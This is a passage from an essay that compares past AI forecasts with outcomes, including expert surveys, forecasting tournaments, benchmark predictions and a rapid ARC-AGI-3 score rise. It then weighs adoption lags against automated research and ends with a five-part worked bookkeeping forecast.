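| Metaculus users | 69 of 111, by June 2023 | Scores on AI tests | Computing power and numbers of research papers |
| 169 specialists and superforecasters, 2022 | 38 of 172, not all about AI | Scores on AI tests | Green hydrogen and carbon capture |
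| 421 respondents to AI Digest, for 2025 | 10 of 11 | Revenue, one risk level and most test scores | Public concern and one test score |

Alexander counts six late milestones for the 2016 survey, but his table shows eight, including three that were late by a year or less. By the table's count, the researchers were slightly too optimistic, though far less so than the 1973 Delphi panel.

The 2022 survey looks worse than it was because its earliest median date was 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 could only count as early. Even so, the researchers had given eight of the nine milestones reached by then less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If they had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would have come that early. Some of the nine had already been reached when the researchers answered.

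Researchers made one of their largest errors about mathematics. In 2016 their median date for a machine proving theorems worthy of a top journal was 2066, and in 2022 it was 2037. OpenAI's models did this in 2026, so the delay ratio was 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 for the first forecast and 4 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.27 for the second. Some tasks that sound easier took longer than forecast. The 2016 group expected AI to beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2020, and it still hadn't in 2023.

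The participants in the 2022 tournament were also too pessimistic about AI. Across four AI tests, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. But the same people were far too optimistic about another new technology, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Specialists expected these machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

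AI Digest's respondents did better on tests, perhaps because they were forecasting only a year ahead.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
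| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, an error about as large as the one in INPUT's 1985 forecast for expert-system tools, which was too high. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which was months out of date and should have been about $6.4 billion. But respondents who expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion from the correct figure. The group was not especially sceptical about AI, since half of them expected machines to outdo workers at every task by 2030.

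Revenue shows that customers are paying but not whether their work has changed. There is less evidence about wider effects, and it is mixed. Respondents expected public concern to be about three times as high as it was. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it. Metaculus users overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, but Prieto doubts that these measures are very informative about AI. For example, the ranking of supercomputers he used mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations.

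None of these groups was very accurate. Prieto found that Metaculus only narrowly beat chance in the tournament. When its forecasts were too high, the result was often below the bottom tenth of its predicted range. AI Digest's respondents could give 80% confidence ranges. About 87% of the ranges for software repair contained the right answer, but only 58% of those for revenue did.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

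ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and they score higher if they use fewer moves. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that in November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first to reach 100%. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quoted figures that put the later version at 70.3% on the standard set-up.

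The standard set-up lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The other set-up preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of similar settings on an earlier model. Some of the apparent weakness in March may therefore have come from the set-up. But the score under the standard set-up still rose from under 1% to 70% in eight months.

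Suppose someone had predicted in March that a model would pass 60% within a year. Multiplying that year by the old factor of 3.3 would have moved the date to the middle of 2029, but GPT-6 Astra passed 60% in less than six months.

A perfect score still doesn't make a model easy to use. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble identifying what the user wants, and that most feedback was negative. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra's result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world. Treating a test score as a forecast of usefulness is an error similar to mistaking demonstrations for products, as people did in the 1980s.

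### Does short-term accuracy help with long-term forecasts?

There is little sign so far that the people who did best on recent questions can tell us when human-level AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected machines to outdo workers at everything by 2030 scored about as well on the five tests as those who expected it later.

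Sempere suggests that people who make many short-term forecasts learn that things usually change more slowly than expected, and that this lesson may mislead them over longer periods. Always predicting no change is an extreme example. If a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, someone who says 0% will look slightly better than someone who says 2% until the disaster happens. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur.

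Long-term forecasts also vary with the wording of the question. In the 2016 survey, researchers' median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply. A discount based on the record of the 1980s can't correct for that 77-year difference.

### Will organisations or automated research set the pace?

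Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than how quickly the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which also counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

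Medicine is one example that Kapoor and colleagues use. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, a saving of 30%. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the length of trials as fixed, and ask how regulators could safely shorten them.

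The expert-systems era supports the argument that adoption can lag far behind capability. PUFF could interpret lung tests by 1980, yet few hospitals used such programs, and the automated motorway of 1997 worked but was not adopted. The rapid growth of AI companies' revenue is some evidence that customers now adopt AI faster, though buying a subscription takes much less time than reorganising a hospital.

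The main reply is that AI could automate AI research. Nobody could predict when the missing ideas would arrive, but AI systems that can look for them may find them sooner, and each improved system could speed up work on the next. I. J. Good's dates for such a process were wrong, but they didn't test the idea, because no machine of his time could do research.

OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (quoted by ptd, 2026, in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*). By the company's own estimate, the model helps about as much as an extra, highly capable engineer for each of its researchers would have in 2024, but helping researchers is different from replacing them. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team sees a growing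 gap between open-ended tasks and those whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly. Mowshowitz, however, doubts that a lack of "research taste", the ability to choose promising experiments, will hold back automated research for long.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and that it underrates the changes superintelligent AI may bring. Readers' motives don't show that the essay is wrong, but the point about superintelligence is stronger, since nobody has seen institutions respond to it. Still, in the drug example, even instant laboratory work would leave eight years of trials unless AI also changed how people run or regulate them. Automated research would therefore make the old record a poor guide to AI's abilities well before it made the record a poor guide to adoption.

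### One forecast in five parts

One example is the forecast that AI will take over bookkeeping for small American companies within five years and put most bookkeepers out of work. It contains at least five claims, and the record affects each one differently. The probabilities below are judgements meant to illustrate the method, and every deadline is the end of 2031.

| Part | Test | First estimate | Revised estimate | Revised 80% range |
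|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | AI does a month's accounts for 100 real companies as accurately as experienced bookkeepers, without help | 90% | 90% | First success between 2027 and 2031 |
| Product | A company sells this service without routine human checks and pays for its errors | 85% | 75% | First sale between 2027 and 2035 |
| Adoption | Half of companies with fewer than 50 employees use such a service for most of their bookkeeping | 60% | 25% | 0 to 65% of companies |
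| Revenue | Vendors worldwide earn at least $10 billion a year from AI bookkeeping, with or without human checks | 34% | 42% | $2 billion to $32 billion |
| Social effect | The United States has half as many bookkeeping clerks as in 2026 | 40% | 5% | A fall of 5% to 40% |

The estimate for ability doesn't change. The Delphi panel's long delays are a reason to lower it, but recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress, and bookkeeping is fairly easy to check because the accounts have to match the bank's records. A lower estimate would be sensible for a task that is harder to check, such as advising the owner whether to expand.

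The product forecast warrants a modest cut because a product needs more than ability, since someone has to accept responsibility for its mistakes. The adoption forecast warrants a large cut because none of the three old forecasts about use inside organisations came true on time, and the recent tournaments hardly tested this kind of claim. Three cases are too few to justify lowering it close to zero. Small companies also already use accounting software, so a vendor could add AI through an update, whereas an expert system needed new rules for each customer. The revised figure still implies a one-in-three chance of adoption if the product exists by the deadline (25 ÷ 75).

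The record is a reason to widen revenue forecasts more than to raise or lower them. Analysts in the 1980s expected far too much revenue, but AI Digest's respondents expected too little, and their ranges were too narrow. If a forecast is $8 billion with an 80% range of $4 billion to $16 billion, widening the range to $2 billion to $32 billion around the same estimate raises the chance of reaching $10 billion from about 34% to 42%. This assumes the estimate is as likely to be too low by a given factor as too high. The wider range also makes very low revenue more likely.

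This record lowers the probability of the jobs forecast the most. Halving an occupation in five years would be much faster than the declines during office automation, when the numbers of American secretaries and bank tellers fell by less than a fifth in more than a decade. The probability isn't zero because Nilsson may be right that a sufficiently general AI system could also do the tasks that displaced workers would otherwise move to.
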